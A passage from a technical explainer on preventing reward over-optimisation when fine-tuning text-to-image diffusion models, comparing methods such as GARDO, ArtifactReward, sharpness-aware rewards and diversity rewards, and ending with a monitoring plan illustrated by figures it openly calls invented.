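| Reward and training | Steps | Reward score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, penalty on every image (β = 0.01) | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
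| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text accuracy, no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text accuracy, penalty on every image (β = 0.01) | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised runs on both tasks, with much less damage to the HPSv3 score. On GenEval, however, its HPSv3 score was below the original generator's 9.70 and the 10.17 from the run with a penalty on every image. The paper by He and colleagues also reports ImageReward and the aesthetic score as outside measures, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise. The paper reports no human votes.

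Replacing the reference is risky because many small moves can add up to a large one. When He and colleagues extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. Both were still falling slowly at the end of the run.

### Adding rewards for what the first one misses

Hong and colleagues built a cheap scorer for structural faults from about 200 labelled images. Instead of training a network, they asked an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used its probabilities for the two answers as the reward:

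p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure then refined the question's wording. In each round, it collected images that the model misjudged under the current wording, used those errors to generate revised questions, and kept the versions for which the model assigned the highest probability to the correct answers. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

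This scorer, ArtifactReward, scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 test pairs, compared with 53% for HPS. If some of those images were also used to refine the question, the 80% slightly overstates its accuracy. In the handbag-and-toaster example, ArtifactReward gives the clean image 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44, a difference that outweighs HPS's higher score for the flawed image. With equal weights on HPS, the object detector and ArtifactReward, the clean image now has the higher total, 1.92 against 1.63.

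Adding ArtifactReward to training on HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58, with GPT-4o as the judge. Hong and colleagues expected the lower aesthetic score, because the images had less exaggerated colours. The method needs few labels, but every training image needs another pass through a vision-language model. ArtifactReward also gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong, and longer training could favour the faults it misses.

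A second reward can also limit over-optimisation of the first more broadly. When Liang, Zhang and Yang trained on GenEval alone, the images showed the requested objects but often lost their backgrounds. Adding HPS restored richer scenes, presumably because a bare background lowers the HPS score. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang, Zhang and Yang continue to recommend early stopping.

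Training on all three rewards slows progress on each one. The table compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 300 iterations of training on either a single reward or all three, using the method that Liang, Zhang and Yang propose.

| Reward | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.303 | 0.277 |

With GRPO, the drop on GenEval was larger, from 0.962 to 0.771. Prompts for each reward made up a third of the combined training, so some of the shortfall may come from less training on each task rather than from conflict between the rewards. He et al. also found that with a reward mix of 80% text accuracy and 10% each of two preference scores, the model learned to render text much more slowly than with GARDO. Arena's vetoes are more selective, because they remove the preference reward only when a detector finds an exploit.

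### Making the score harder to exploit with small changes

Some exploits rely on changes that a person would barely notice. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare them to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their remedy leaves the scorer as it is but replaces each image's score with the lowest score among very similar images:

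r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ < ρ

Checking every similar image would be impossible, so they take one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small ρ, the result is approximately

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖∇r(x)‖

The method therefore lowers an image's score if a tiny change to the image would reduce it sharply. If one image scores 10 but drops to 4 after an invisible change, it counts as 4. An image that scores 8 and drops only to 7 counts as 7, so training favours the second image. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, calculating each update after a small change to the weights that lowers the score.

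When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2, steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Both steepness and image quality change during training, so these correlations don't establish that one causes the other. The results of training with the flattened score are better evidence. On one set of test prompts, ordinary AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened score, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. ReFL's PickScore started higher and rose less, from 21.96 to 22.13.

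In a study with 17 people, images from generators trained with the flattened score won 57% to 65% of visual quality comparisons against images from generators trained with the same methods but without it. Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

Each update needs extra gradient calculations, and the tests cover only methods that pass gradients through the scorer, not GRPO. Flattening also can't correct a scorer's broad preference. If a scorer favours saturated colours, images very similar to a saturated picture are also saturated and score highly.

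### Choosing what to train

Qwen's team trained mostly on the high-noise steps because using all 40 steps led to rapid over-optimisation. This gives the generator less opportunity to add small details that raise the score without improving the image, though it may also limit real improvements in texture. The team doesn't report how many steps it kept or how much the restriction changed the results.

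Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, instead apply the preference reward only during the middle denoising steps. During the noisiest steps, they reward the generator for moving away from the starting noise, and during the last steps they penalise distance from the original generator's picture. To compare methods fairly, they trained each one until the aesthetic score used as the reward was about 6.0. At that point, ordinary DDPO had lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 21.29 to 20.99, while DDPO with the three stages had raised it to 21.56. Some damage appeared once the aesthetic score passed about 7.

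The choice of steps doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the method also gives a bonus for exploring different pictures in the middle stage. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, giving an exploration bonus at every step produced nearly three quarters of the full method's gain in aesthetic score.

Teams must also decide whether to train with classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. When Qwen's team used guidance both to make the training images and to update the generator, the images eventually became incoherent. Without guidance at either stage, the rewards rose steadily, but the generator lost artistic styles and the ability to draw well-known people. The team therefore used guidance to make the images but left it out of the updates.

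Krea trained without guidance at either stage and reports quick improvement. Liang, Zhang and Yang also got their highest and steadiest reward without guidance. But in Qwen's experiment, the reward rose while styles disappeared. A team that trains without guidance should therefore check separately that the generator can still draw a range of named styles.

### Protecting variety

Chen and colleagues, who built DivGenBench, try to preserve variety by correcting the scorer's bias. HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the image into vectors and scores how similar they are. Their method, D²-Align, learns a single vector b and uses it to shift the prompt's vector e:

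e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋), with ω > 1

The scorer then compares the image with ẽ instead of e. With ω = 2, the shift is about three times as large as it would be from adding b alone. The first stage trains b to maximise the corrected score of the generator's images while the generator stays fixed. The second stage trains the generator on the corrected score while b stays fixed.

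According to Chen and colleagues, the shift removes the inflated scores that HPS-v2.1 gives to glossy images. Presumably b moves the target towards pictures that the original generator already makes, so an oily finish adds less to the score. With the correction, DanceGRPO covered more art styles than the original generator did, but its gain in HPS-v2.1 was much smaller. The correction requires an extra training stage for one vector. D²-Align depends on a scorer with separate vectors for text and images, so it would need changes to work with vision-language models such as HPSv3. The same b applies to every prompt, so it can't correct a bias that differs between portraits and posters.

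To reward diversity, GARDO uses DINOv3 again to measure the distance d between each image and its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies the image's advantage by d only if the advantage is positive, so a strange picture with a negative advantage gains nothing from being different. Suppose two pictures of a dog both have an advantage of 1. If one is nearly a copy of another picture (d = 0.05) and the other is more distinctive (d = 0.30), their advantages become 0.05 and 0.30.

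On GenEval, this raised GARDO's HPSv3 score from 8.61 to 9.27 and its diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original generator's 21.84. It was less effective with DiffusionNFT, where diversity fell to 14.57 even with the full method.

Krea found that a diversity reward has to remain strong throughout training. Its prompt expander, the language model that adds detail to short prompts, could settle on a single safe style that scored well. Lee and colleagues therefore rewarded differences between the images generated for each prompt, also measured with DINOv3. When they reduced the reward's weight during training, the images quickly became less varied once the weight fell below a certain level, which they don't report. The same could happen to an image generator, because the other rewards continue to favour whichever style scores best.

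Diversity measures can also miss some kinds of repetition. A set of portraits with different clothes and backgrounds may count as varied even if every person has the same face.

### Retraining the scorer on new images

A team can also pause training to correct the scorer's errors on the images the generator now makes. The team generates new images, asks people to compare them, and retrains the scorer on the old and new comparisons before continuing.

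Suppose the old comparisons were between dull pictures, and the more saturated image won 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41 in its favour. The generator has since learned to use vivid colours, and the more saturated of its current images wins only 35% of the time, a gap of −0.62. If the new comparisons make up 10% of the training data, the more saturated image still wins 57.5% overall. A scorer that treats extra saturation the same way in every picture would keep rewarding it until the new comparisons had more than 40% of the weight. A more flexible scorer could learn that extra colour improves dull pictures and spoils vivid ones, but it would need enough examples of both.

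Several recent projects have tested parts of this approach on images. In the *HPSv3++* study, retraining on Qwen-Image pictures widened the spread of those pictures' scores. Mao and colleagues corrected PickScore during training, and experts preferred the resulting images. Krea trained its aesthetic scorer on preference data that included its own generator's images, but reports no comparison with a scorer trained without them. The most direct test would be to run the same training twice and collect new human comparisons partway through only one run.

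One round of 2,000 new comparisons takes about five and a half hours at ten seconds per vote, but the team may need several rounds because the generator will keep changing. Retraining the scorer can shift the scale of its scores, so the team has to rescore saved versions of the generator before comparing them. The team should keep some of the new comparisons out of training to test the scorer. New votes won't fix faults that voters overlook, such as an extra finger in the background.

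### A monitoring plan with five checkpoints

Suppose a team trains a generator on a preference scorer for 1,000 steps and saves a version every 200 steps. With each version, it generates one image for each of 400 prompts not used in training. For each prompt, one person compares the new image with the original generator's, without knowing which is which, and another inspects the new image at full size for defects. The team also measures how similar the faces are in images generated from a fixed set of portrait prompts. The figures below are invented.

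| Step | Reward score | Win rate against the original | Images with a defect | Similarity of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | 11% | 0.28 |
| 200 | 10.9 | 56% | 11% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 11.6 | 61% | 12% | 0.29 |
| 600 | 12.1 | 62% | 19% | 0.34 |
| 800 | 12.5 | 57% | 27% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 48% | 36% | 0.45 |

The reward score stops tracking the human votes after step 400. Over the next 200 steps, the score rises by 0.5, but the win rate rises by only 1 point, well within the 5-point margin of error for 400 votes. By step 1,000, the score is at its highest, but people no longer prefer the new images to the original generator's.

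The team should keep the version from step 400, even though step 600 has a slightly higher win rate. That difference could easily be due to chance, while defects rose from 12% to 19%, an increase larger than its margin of error of about 5 points. Faces have also started to look more alike. People voting quickly may have missed the new defects.

The team should then confirm the 61% win rate with another 400 votes on new prompts. If the win rate on these is 59%, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 64%, which is still a clear improvement. The whole plan takes 2,400 votes, or nearly seven hours at ten seconds each, plus the time to inspect defects.

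A rule set in advance, such as pausing when the share of images with defects rises 5 points above the original generator's, would have stopped the run at step 600 and saved 400 steps. To improve the generator further, the team can go back to step 400 and add an artifact reward to reduce the defects and a diversity reward to vary the faces. The team can also retrain the scorer on the votes from step 600, but will then need new votes to test the scorer.
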